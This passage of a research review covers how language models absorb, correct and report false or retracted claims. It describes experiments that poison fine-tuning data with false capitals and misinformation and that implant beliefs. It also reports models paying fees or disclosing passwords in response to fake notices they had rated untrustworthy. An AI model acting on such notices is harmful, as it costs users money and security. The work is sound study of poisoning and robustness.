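One variation did prevent the model from adopting the claims. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which the assistant affirmed the claim, each with a system prompt that set out the false account, stated that it was false, and told the assistant to pretend it was true. When they removed the system prompt after training and asked their usual questions, the model no longer answered as if the claim were true, whichever class the claim belonged to.

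Both the instruction to pretend and the conversational format contributed to this result.

| Text added to the training material | In documents | In conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that the content is false | Belief fell only for egregious claims | Belief fell only for egregious claims |
| An instruction to pretend that the content is true | No belief in egregious claims; weaker belief on a test that sets the true and false accounts side by side | No belief in any class of claim |

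The researchers think that the instruction causes training to alter a role-playing mode of the model and leave its ordinary, truthful mode unchanged. This fits the view that models learn to represent who is speaking and why, but the behavioural results do not establish it. A simpler possibility is that the model may have predicted the false replies fairly well before training, because assistants already tend to follow system prompts. The loss would then have been low from the start, so training would have changed the weights less.

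The method has limited use for retractions. When preparing the training data, developers would need to know which claims to treat as false. A model that learned to pretend a withdrawn finding was true might avoid believing it, but would not learn from this that a journal had withdrawn it.

### False statements without a trigger

Many studies of tampered training data use a trigger, a phrase that activates the false behaviour when it appears in a prompt. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied false statements that need no trigger. They trained eight models on text that gave some countries the wrong capital, such as Berlin for France, and repeated each false statement 1,000 times.

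Each model also had a matched control, trained on the same number of sentences in the same positions but with the true capitals. This control is important because extra training can damage a model even when the text is accurate. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, one Qwen model lost 4.39 percentage points after training on false capitals, and its control lost only 0.31 points less.

In direct tests, Tian and Rizoiu compared the probabilities a model gave to the true and false capitals as endings to a sentence. After training on false capitals, the eight models gave the false capital the higher probability in 95.8% to 100% of cases on average.

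For the two smallest Qwen models, the training text also contained 465 true statements about each affected country. When the researchers added 500 false ones, the models preferred the false capital in about 55% of cases, and with 1,000 they preferred it in every case. The models had presumably learned the real capitals in pretraining, yet their answers roughly followed the balance of true and false statements in the new text.

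Tian and Rizoiu then used a game called Guess the Capital to test whether the false answers affected decisions. A fixed program has eight city cards, including a country's true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four of the cities. The program then picks the card that best fits the answers, using a rule that can correct one wrong answer. Because the program never changes, its choice can differ only if the model's answers differ.

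| Model | Preferred the false capital in direct tests after false training | Picked the false card: truthful training → false training | Picked the true card: truthful training → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

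False training raised the share of false cards in all eight models, by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, far less than the direct tests might suggest. Accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Some of the additional errors were cards that named neither the true capital nor the false one, because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city.

A correct direct answer did not guarantee a sound decision either. After training with 500 false statements per country, the smallest Qwen model still ranked the true capital first in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which the choice moved from the true card to the false one. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way in only about three games. In the 15 cases, the true capital's margin had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15, measured in natural log probability per token, a change that a test recording only the top-ranked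 answer would miss.

The format of the tests explains part of the gap. The direct tests used sentences similar to the training text, while the game used unfamiliar questions and corrected isolated mistakes. But error correction does not explain the whole gap. On a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest Qwen model gave the answer that fit the false capital in 42.4% of games, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained models.

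Less varied training text may also explain why these falsehoods spread less than the ones that Slocum and colleagues implanted. Tian and Rizoiu used five sentence templates for the capitals. When Slocum and colleagues varied their documents more without adding any, answers to direct questions barely changed, but models used the claim much more in indirect tasks. A much-cited finding reaches a model in varied forms, including reviews, news stories, textbooks and social media posts.

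### A false story about bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu also used misinformation that had circulated on Facebook. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had actually reported taking various kinds of legal action against 183 people, and charging 24 for allegedly lighting fires on purpose.

The researchers trained copies of a Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. In the main experiment, the posts made up less than 2% of the training text. The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a search for that number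 would have missed the other eight false accounts.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the number and the legal wording separately. Models trained on passages that described arrests for arson asserted such arrests in 58% of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 67% when they gave 183. Models trained on passages that described charges never asserted arson arrests, even when the number was wrong. Each percentage comes from only 12 answers, but the wording had the same effect in all three training runs. A model could similarly fail to reproduce the exact effect size in Wang and Fan's paper and still state that ChatGPT greatly improves learning.

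Models trained on the corrected posts still made factual errors, even though the posts were accurate. They usually avoided the story about arrests, but they gave the wrong number of charges in half of their answers, often 14 instead of 24.

### What correction restored

Tian and Rizoiu tried two ways to repair the models that had learned false capitals. They continued training some on text that left out the affected countries, and trained others on the true statements.

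Further training on data without the false statements did not stop the models from repeating them. In one set of runs, the models began their answers with the false capital in 121 of 165 cases before this training and in 146 afterwards. Developers who delete a withdrawn paper from their training data would therefore protect models they train from scratch, but might not change a model that has already learned the paper's finding.

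Training on true statements restored the direct answers, but its effect on the game depended partly on how the false statements had entered the training data. In one study, the false statements had replaced the true ones. After correction, these models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons but picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from chance. Models whose earlier training data had been truthful picked the right card in 88.4% of games after the same correction.

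After the correction, the models' yes-or-no answers were almost unrelated to the right ones. These models had scored between 81.1% and 93.5% before it, so their scores fell during the corrective training. They had not gone back to the false capital, which they chose in only 25 of 825 games.

In the other study, the false statements had appeared alongside true ones. This mix is closer to the situation after a retraction, since a withdrawn claim and the criticism of it usually circulate together. Correction again restored the direct answers, and accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. Models with a false history did worse than those with a truthful one in some runs but not in others.

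The collapse occurred in one Qwen model over three runs. In Llama and Gemma, correction damaged the truthfully trained versions too, so the false statements may not have caused the loss. The experiment is a good reason to check more than the direct answer after correcting a model, but it does not show how often correction has this side effect.

Adding information to the prompt worked better against the bushfire story. When prompts included an explanation of the different categories of police action, none of the 12 answers from models trained on the false posts said there had been arson arrests, though three still gave the wrong number of charges.

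### Reading falsity from activations

Behaviour alone cannot establish whether a model has come to represent a claim as true or only responds as if it were, so researchers also examine the model's activations. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to label a statement true or false.

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on general-knowledge questions with true and false answers, then applied it to the implanted claims. For most classes of claim, the probe labelled the implanted answer true and the correct answer false. Egregious claims were again the main exception. The probe gave similar results for models that had only read the claim in a system prompt. Those models often abandoned the claim under pressure, so a "true" label from the probe is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

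In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model. They trained a probe to distinguish false statements from true ones, testing it each time on a claim it had not seen. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Even where the probe succeeded, the model may not have represented the claim as false. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that style.

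The Jacobian lens translates activations from the middle of a network into words. It uses a linear approximation of how an activation at one layer affects the final layer, then applies the model's output step to rank possible tokens. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used it on Qwen3-8B in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* They counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens came from a list of English and Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". They took one set of readings just after a statement in the prompt and averaged them over the middle layers.

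| Model | Statement in the prompt | Average number of falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Fine-tuned on this false statement | False | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned on a different false statement | False | 0.324 |

The original model registered the false statements as false. After fine-tuning on one of them, the reading for that statement fell to the level of a true statement. The reading for other false statements also fell, from 0.534 to 0.324, which suggests that training on one falsehood weakened the model's response to falsehoods in general.

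Sutradhar and Roger found a related side effect when they asked models whether things were real or fictional. The original model gave invented entities, such as a mineral called orrenite, an average 0.8% probability of being real. In models fine-tuned on one false fact, the average rose to 34.3%. Their confidence that real things exist hardly changed.

A low reading could be misleading if fine-tuning had changed the activations so much that the original lens no longer fitted them. Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model and got the same results. This makes a faulty lens less likely, but a model could still represent a statement as false without any of the listed words appearing in the lens output.

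The readings were also inconsistently related to behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger had trained one model to accept any fact placed in a special part of its prompt. The lens showed little sign of falsity in that model, but after two rebuttals the model still asserted the false facts in only 47% of conversations. The readings did not predict which facts it would keep (rank correlation 0.03, where 0 means no relationship). After further training that rewarded the model for using a fact without mentioning the prompt, the correlation was −0.37, so it was somewhat less likely to keep facts with stronger signs of falsity. The lens may reveal a broad difference between models without measuring how firmly a model holds a particular claim.

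Neither tool measures a claim's status. The probes sort statements into true and false, and the lens's English word list does not include "retracted", "disputed" or "unverified". A model that treats a finding as true could also have learned that the journal withdrew the paper, but neither tool would show this.

### Differences from pretraining and real retractions

These are only some of the experiments in which researchers have trained models on labelled falsehoods. False claims also took up a far larger share of the training text in these experiments than a retracted paper's claims normally would. In the main experiments by Slocum and colleagues, half of the documents concerned one claim, and belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. In the experiments with false capitals on the smallest Qwen models, false statements made up about 35% of the training text at the higher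 dose. In pretraining, by contrast, the several hundred papers that cite Wang and Fan would be scattered through an enormous amount of unrelated text.

Training a model on many documents about a single false claim probably makes it learn the claim more firmly, and may also make disclaimers less effective. Pretraining data contain fact-checks, corrections and retraction notices on many subjects, from which a model might learn how a warning should affect its answers. A model could not learn this from the disclaimed documents, because they repeated the same kind of warning about one claim and never showed an answer that took the warning into account. Some developers try to fill this gap with tags that teach a model which documents to trust.

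Tian and Rizoiu cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which false documents changed models' factual preferences during pretraining, and some effects survived later training as an assistant. They also cite work by Alber and colleagues on medical models, in which reviewers judged whether each model's text was harmful without knowing how the model had been trained. Both are studies of poisoned data, so they bear on whether models absorb falsehoods in pretraining, but not on whether labelling the falsehoods would prevent it.

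In experiments by Slocum and colleagues on open models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, belief in the implanted claims was at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. The most capable models they tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. More capable models now exist, and the trend may not hold for them.

Retracted claims also differ from invented ones because the model may have no established answer to replace them, whereas it can replace the false baking temperature with the 350°F it learned in pretraining. The disclaimers labelled the content false, which is a stronger and simpler message than most retraction notices contain. They still failed for plausible claims, which suggests that vaguer notices would do no better under similar training, though only an experiment with real notices could confirm this.

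## Experiments that give models corrected, outdated or conflicting sources

A correction can also reach a model through its context, in a document that a user pastes in or a search returns. The model then doesn't need to have learned the claim's status in training, but it still has to use that status when it answers. The right answer depends on what has happened to the claim. If a company has a new chief executive, the model should replace the old name with the new one. If a journal has withdrawn a study, the model should stop counting it as evidence, even if no new finding replaces it. If credible sources disagree and nobody has settled the matter, the model should report the disagreement.

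### Replacing an outdated fact

Wikipedia keeps its old versions, so it is a convenient source of facts that have changed. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and used software to pick out sentences in which a fact had changed. A language model turned each change into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. This produced 96,124 questions, and the researchers tested three models on 10,000 of them.

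The prompts made it easy to tell which passage was newer by giving the current date and the date each passage was last modified. They also included an instruction to prioritise the most recent information. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1.

In every run below, the model received one passage with the current answer and two on a similar subject that didn't answer the question. The arrows show the effect of adding one outdated passage.

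| Model | Correct | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% → 80.8% | 2.8% → 4.6% | 4.3% → 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% → 68.5% | 5.6% → 12.1% | 4.9% → 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% → 53.7% | 18.8% → 26.4% | 4.1% → 19.9% |

The longer prompt does not explain the drop. Llama 3.1 70B still answered 92.6% of questions correctly when given six unhelpful passages instead of two, and no outdated one.

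Ouyang and colleagues also ran the models with a simulated search engine, which sometimes missed the current passage. Even when set to favour recent documents, it included an outdated one in its top five results for about half of the questions. The models often gave confident wrong answers when a search returned only outdated passages, but were more likely to say that they didn't know when it returned neither an outdated nor a current passage.

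The order of the passages strongly affected accuracy, even though the dates already showed which passage was newer. With only the current and the outdated passage in the context, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90.1% of the time when the newer passage came first and 75.1% when it came last. Qwen did better when the newer passage came last, with 70.0% correct compared with 42.1% when it came first. Ordering search results to suit one of these models would therefore make the other less accurate.

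The researchers then checked whether each model could tell which passages were current. When Llama 3.1 70B classified both passages correctly, only 4.2% of its answers were wrong. When it recognised the outdated passage but not the current one, 35.9% were wrong. Ouyang and colleagues correctly conclude that spotting outdated text doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid using it. But in the second case, the model had no passage it considered current to rely on. Easier questions could also explain why classifying both passages correctly usually went with a correct answer.

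The outdated passages in this test came from earlier versions of the same articles, so they were often almost identical to the current ones apart from the changed fact. Outdated pages elsewhere on the web differ more from current ones, and a retraction notice differs even more from the retracted paper.

### Newer models and the effect of dates

The three models in these experiments date from 2024. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tests twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, with evidence from dated official sources. Its main finding is that an outdated document can cause a model to give a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly without any document. Models were close to perfect on long-settled items and substantially worse on recent changes.

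The test also isolates the effect of the date by showing each model the same old document twice, once with an evaluation date when the document was still valid and once with a later date. The score is the rate of old answers on the earlier date minus the rate on the later one. A model that always followed the document would score zero, and a model that followed it only while it was valid would score 100 percentage points. The same design would suit retractions, since a finding can be reasonable to cite one year and not the next.

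Adding a date to the question can also help when the model is given no document. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) uses 8,746 cases in which one person succeeded another in a position, such as head of government or company chairperson. The researchers asked models who holds the position, then asked again with "As of" and a date from the new holder's term. *ViAdminShift* (2026), which tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, summarises the results. Four models without assistant training favoured the old holder over the new one in 4.1% to 10.3% of the cases kept for analysis, even though the new name could still be recovered from the model. Adding a one-line date restored the new name in 61% to 81% of those failures.

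The format of a question has a similar effect. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes a test called evolveQA, built from time-stamped reports by Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization. Accuracy fell by 6% to 31% on facts that had changed. Models often chose the current answer from a list of options but gave an outdated one when they had to write the answer themselves. A multiple-choice test can therefore overstate how often a model will give users the current answer.

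### Discounting evidence that no longer counts

In all of these tests, a newer answer replaces the outdated one. A retraction may only remove support for a claim, so the right response is often lower confidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested whether models lower their confidence when they receive evidence that conflicts with the correct answer. Confidence tended to fall, but for most models the change was not statistically significant. Only GPT-4o, when it stated its confidence in words, became both less confident and less accurate, as expected if it took the evidence at face value. In the other cases, the models may have ignored the evidence or responded too inconsistently for the test to detect.

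A model's stated confidence may also poorly predict what it does next. For *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 196 false notices that called for an action, such as paying a fee, disclosing a password or changing the time of an event. They paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. A model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, a user then asked it to carry out the action with simulated tools for payments, messages, web forms and calendars.

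The next table shows the share of notices that each model acted on. The warning was a short message telling the model to expect misleading content.

| Model | False notices, no rating | False notices, rating first | False notices it had rated 3 or lower | False notices, rating and warning | Genuine notices, rating first → rating and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96% → 78% |
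| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89% → 48% |

Models sometimes acted on notices they had rated low. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every false request for payments or passwords but acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules, locations and procedures, which it had rated only 1.70 on average. Kanaan and colleagues think recognisable danger influenced the model more than credibility did. The models also could not check whether an event had moved, which makes these cases harder to judge than a paper with a retraction notice attached.

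Asking for a rating changed the behaviour that the rating was meant to predict. Harmful actions were on average 15 percentage points more common when no rating was requested. Asking a model whether a source is reliable before giving it a task may therefore make the model look safer in tests than it is in ordinary use, where few users ask that question first.

Much of the gap between ratings and actions came from the user's request. In a variation, users forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, without naming the action. Models then acted on 27% of the notices they distrusted, down from 67%, but they also carried out fewer genuine requests. By contrast, adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the average rating by almost a full point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. A request for a literature review based on a particular paper is a similarly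 direct instruction, so a model might use a withdrawn finding that it would have called unreliable if the user had asked about its quality. The experiment did not include scientific papers, so this prediction still needs testing.

### Warnings and general suspicion

A warning is only helpful if it makes a model more selective about which notices it acts on. It did this for Gemma 2 27B, where the gap between how often the model acted on genuine notices and how often it acted on false ones widened from 27 to 40 percentage points. In Gemini 3.6 Flash, the gap narrowed from 60 to 41 points. The warning prevented most of Gemini's harmful actions, but it also stopped the model from completing almost half of the genuine tasks it had previously completed. Whether that is an improvement depends on how costly a mistaken payment is compared with a missed one.

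Kanaan and colleagues also measured suspicion and discrimination separately. They measured discrimination by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen genuine item above a randomly chosen misleading one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. In one set of experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, adding examples of misleading text made the model much more suspicious but changed this measure by less than 0.005. Adding an unrelated message had much the same effect. Gemma 2 27B also gave lower ratings after an unrelated message, and its ratings fell further for genuine items than for misleading ones.

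Those experiments used machine-written news stories intended to mislead. When two people checked 150 of the stories, they judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable and 8 misleading, and found none that was verifiably false. The models' ratings therefore show how easily extra text can shift a model's general level of trust, but they provide little evidence about how well it detects falsehoods.

The warning made all five models better at telling notices constructed to be false from genuine ones, but better ratings didn't always lead to better actions. Qwen3 14B's ratings improved in this way, yet it still acted on nearly all of the notices.

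Training on the actions themselves had a larger effect. Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned two models to refuse false notices and act on genuine ones, then tested them on scam text messages and false claims from fact-checking archives. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way acted on 27% of the messages when it rated each one first, compared with 97% for a version trained only on genuine notices. Without the rating step, the model trained to refuse false notices acted on 71%, though this figure varied considerably between training runs.

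### Taking back an answer

A model's own earlier sentences are part of its context too, and some of them are wrong. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied whether models take back a wrong answer without a prompt from the user. (They call this "retraction", but it has nothing to do with publishers.)

For example, the researchers would ask a model for a politician born in New York City, supply the model's own wrong answer, "Hillary Clinton", and let it continue writing. They kept only wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong. When asked separately where Clinton was born, it had to name somewhere other than New York City.

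| Model | Wrong answers taken back: people with a given profession and birthplace | Wrong answers taken back: celebrities to be named from a lesser-known parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

The models rarely took back a statement, but they were usually right when they did. They may detect an error and continue anyway, or they may fail to detect it while writing, even though they have the knowledge to find it.

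Yang and Jia's evidence favours the second explanation. They trained linear probes on unrelated questions to read from a model's activations whether it treated an answer as correct. The probes were poor at identifying which answers were correct, but much better at predicting which ones the model would take back. When the researchers pushed the activations at the end of each answer in the "incorrect" direction, the models took back more than 70% of their answers. Pushing them in the other direction reduced the rate almost to zero. The 70% includes correct answers, so the intervention made models more likely to retract answers without necessarily improving their judgement.

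Part of the effect in Llama came from making it keep writing. Normally it stopped right after the name on 74% of the birthplace questions. With the activations pushed towards "incorrect", it almost always continued, often adding a detail, such as a birthplace, that exposed the mistake. Fine-tuning the models to take back wrong answers also worked on similar questions, and it brought the probe's readings closer to the facts.

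These results come mainly from small models that answer immediately. Yang and Jia excluded models that reason at length before answering, because those frequently stop to correct themselves. But the problem of identifying an error when answering one question and missing it when answering another isn't limited to politicians' birthplaces. A model might correctly say that a journal withdrew a paper, then cite the same paper a few paragraphs later.

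### What makes a source convincing

When sources disagree, a model's answer depends partly on which ones influence it. An early study, *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023), placed false statements in the prompts of ChatGPT, Vicuna and Alpaca and attributed them to different sources. The models' accuracy fell further as the stated source became more credible. Slocum and colleagues, however, found that replacing invented experts with famous ones during training had no effect on belief. A model may therefore respond to a source's reputation in its context but learn no less from disreputable sources during training. The two studies used different models and false statements, so the comparison is only suggestive.

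*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024) tested models on real web pages that gave conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame, an artificial sweetener, is linked to cancer. Wan and colleagues looked for features that made a model more likely to adopt a page's answer, and edited pages to test some of them. A page's relevance to the question mattered considerably more than stylistic features that people might use to judge credibility, such as scientific references.

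A model that favours text relevant to the user's question could give a retraction notice less weight than the paper it withdraws. The paper's abstract, or a news story about it, usually answers the question directly, while a notice that cites "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" may not mention the finding. Wan and colleagues did not test retraction notices, and the models they studied are now old.

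### Separating a belief from a fact

To describe a dispute, a model has to report what someone believes without judging whether the belief is true. People can believe a false claim, but they can only know a claim if it is true. A model should be able to report that a researcher believes a finding that it would classify as false.

In 2025, Suzgun and colleagues tested language models with a benchmark called KaBLE. One of its tasks asks, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) reports that Suzgun and colleagues found even capable models more likely to answer no when X was false.

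Nguyen and Salim repeated the task with 500 true and 500 false statements and 18 ways of expressing a belief. They tested ten models with 3 to 70 billion parameters: Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B), Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen 3.5 (4B, 9B, 27B and 35B). With "I believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the statement was true. The gap rose to 50 points with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", the models were right 14 points more often when the statement was false.

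The models often checked the statement instead of answering the question about the user. Nguyen and Salim sampled the models' reasoning and found that about 43% of responses mainly did this. On false statements, those responses were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false statements from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling them they must check facts lowered it to 37.2%.

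Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can recognize what a user believes but confuse this task with judging whether the belief is true. The large effect of one instruction supports this, but "yes" is the right answer to every question, so an instruction that only made models say yes more often would also raise the score. They controlled for this bias in a separate experiment, in which they reduced the model's attention to the statement while it answered. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions about the user's belief in false statements rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy on whether those statements were true fell only from 83% to 80%. Most of the other models improved little or not at all.

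All the statements in the benchmark are clearly true or clearly false. A model is less likely to flatly contradict a disputed finding, but the same habit could lead it to decide which side is right when the user only asked what each side thinks.

### Presenting a dispute

Suppose a student asks whether ChatGPT improves learning. The context contains Wang and Fan's paper, its retraction notice, a favourable meta-analysis that has not been retracted, and the study in which Bartoš and colleagues found severe publication bias. The replies below are invented.

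| Approach | Reply | Treatment of the sources |
|---|---|---|
| False certainty | "Yes. Research shows that ChatGPT has a large positive effect on learning." | Repeats the withdrawn result and omits the doubts |
| False balance | "Experts are divided. Some studies show large gains and others question the evidence, so both views are equally valid." | Mentions the doubts, but still counts the withdrawn paper |
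| Attribution | "Many meta-analyses report benefits. Bartoš and colleagues found severe publication bias in this research and consider a benefit plausible but unproven. One much-cited paper reported a large effect, but its publisher retracted it in 2026." | Links each position to its source and sets the withdrawn paper aside |

The falsely balanced reply sounds cautious, so its fault is harder to notice. The student learns from it that people disagree, but not who they are, what their evidence is, or that some of that evidence no longer counts.

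Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed a way to measure how models present such conflicts. A language model splits a reply into individual claims and compares each claim with each source document. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. One score is the share of claims in conflict. The other is the average, over all claims, of

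contradicting documents ÷ (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

The researchers took 100 contested questions from Wan and colleagues' collection and asked three models to write a short report on the main subject of each, using the conflicting pages. With no guidance about disagreement, 51% of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims were in conflict, as were 53% of GPT-5.4 Nano's and 54% of Qwen3-32B's. Lower figures are meant to be better. A brief instruction to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered them by only one or two points. Detailed instructions to attribute information and note conflicts did no better, and raised Qwen's figure to 56%.

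Those results may understate how well the models described the disputes. For example, two documents might report that a teaching method works and two that it doesn't. The reply "The method works" contains one claim, with two documents on each side, so 100% of its claims are in conflict and its average ratio is 0.5. A better reply would be "Two studies found that the method works, but two others found no effect." If the scoring program treats this as one claim, all four documents support part of it, and both scores are zero. If the program splits the sentence in two and finds two documents against each half, the better reply gets the same scores as the one-sided reply.

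Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest it may explain why detailed instructions didn't help. The measure also gives every document equal weight. A vague statement that the evidence is mixed could score zero even if one side consisted entirely of retracted studies, so a low score does not rule out false balance.

The same method was more useful as feedback. Liu and colleagues gave four models ten web pages for each question in a two-option version of TruthfulQA, told them where their first answers conflicted with the pages, and asked them to answer again. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points for the other three. A general instruction to pay attention to the evidence produced smaller gains.

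Sometimes the feedback led a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. One model first answered correctly that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it. After the feedback, it changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing gum was illegal. Being told that the pages disagreed had not helped it work out which were right. When the researchers had another model, gpt-oss-20b, assess the pages' trustworthiness before it answered again, its accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

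## Audits of chatbots questioned about retracted papers

In most of those experiments, researchers chose or wrote the claims and documents to isolate a single effect. Audits use papers that journals have actually retracted, and put questions about them to chatbots and AI research tools, much as a student or scientist might. If an answer omits a retraction, the model may have no usable information about it. Or it may have the information but not volunteer it, because the question was about something else. A better prompt might fix the second problem, but a model that doesn't know of a retraction has to look it up. (A model "knows" of a retraction, in this sense, if some question that doesn't give the retraction away can get the model to report it.)

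These audits measure different things, depending on the question used. Some questions are about a paper's quality or whether its claim is true, and others are requests for studies on a topic. None of these mentions retraction, so a model has to bring it up unprompted. Other audits use direct questions about whether a journal retracted the paper.

### Judging a paper's quality

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, gave ChatGPT a task in which a retraction should affect the answer. From a list of 56,705 retracted or otherwise doubtful articles, they selected those with the most attention in news media, on Wikipedia and on social media, which left 217 with usable abstracts. Publishers had retracted or withdrawn most of these. The rest included corrected papers, papers under an expression of concern, and a few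 criticized only on sites such as PubPeer, where researchers comment on published work.

In September 2024 the researchers sent each title and abstract to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to grade the research on the UK's national scale of one to four stars. They made each request 30 times, which produced 6,510 reports. They then searched the reports for words such as "retract", "error" and "violation" and read every match. None of the reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. For 73% of the papers, the average grade was between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

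The model's October 2023 training cutoff explains very little of this, because only eight of the 217 papers (4%) first drew serious criticism after that date. The papers were also unusually famous, so the model should have had a better chance of learning about their retractions than about those of ordinary papers.

The model could have taken a retraction into account without mentioning it. It gave 27 papers an average below 2.5 stars, and the distribution of grades had a visible break at that point. But in its reports on those papers, the model gave other reasons, such as weak methods or a lack of novelty. It marked five papers down partly because their topic was controversial. Thelwall and colleagues could not rule out that some knowledge of the retractions had lowered these grades.

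For two further papers, the researchers mistakenly gave the model a retraction notice instead of the abstract. Those papers averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars, close to the lowest possible grade. The model may have graded them low because they were retracted, or because a notice contains no research to grade.

### Judging whether a claim is true

The same team also extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers. They left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, since those retractions don't cast doubt on the findings. They asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each claim was true, without mentioning the paper, and sorted the 610 answers.

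| Answer about the claim | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| True, or probably true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 13.0% |
| Controversial or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established, or not supported by research | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly favourable. The model endorsed 12 of the claims all ten times. It also endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah, although the only fossil of that species is a forgery and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

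The model was consistently doubtful about five claims, three of which concerned Covid-19. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that it had either been trained on a lot of text about these topics or learned safeguards for major public health issues. Either explanation would make its answers about Covid-19 a poor guide to how it treats less prominent retractions.

A favourable answer isn't always a mistake, because a retracted claim can be true and other papers may support it. The audit also had no matching claims from sound papers for comparison. A model that agrees with two-thirds of all plausible scientific statements would produce the same result, so the audit can't show whether retraction made a difference. The figure still measures how often someone who asked about these findings would have received some support for them.

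### Asking directly about retraction

Thelwall later took the 161 papers from this collection that journals had retracted before October 2023 and asked three models whether each had been retracted. The models ran offline, so they could not look anything up, but their training data extended to at least mid-2024. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%).

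The models tended to succeed on the same papers. All three identified the same 14 retractions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if they had answered independently with the same success rates. This is good evidence that the correct answers came from training data rather than guessing. But all three missed the same 125 papers, so combining their answers would have caught only 36 retractions, or 22%.

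Models that correctly reported a retraction often got the details wrong. For example, Gemma recognised that a journal had retracted a paper on superconductivity near room temperature, but attributed this partly to fabricated data. The notice instead said the paper misreported where the materials came from, how the researchers took their measurements and how they processed the data. The models also often named the wrong journal.

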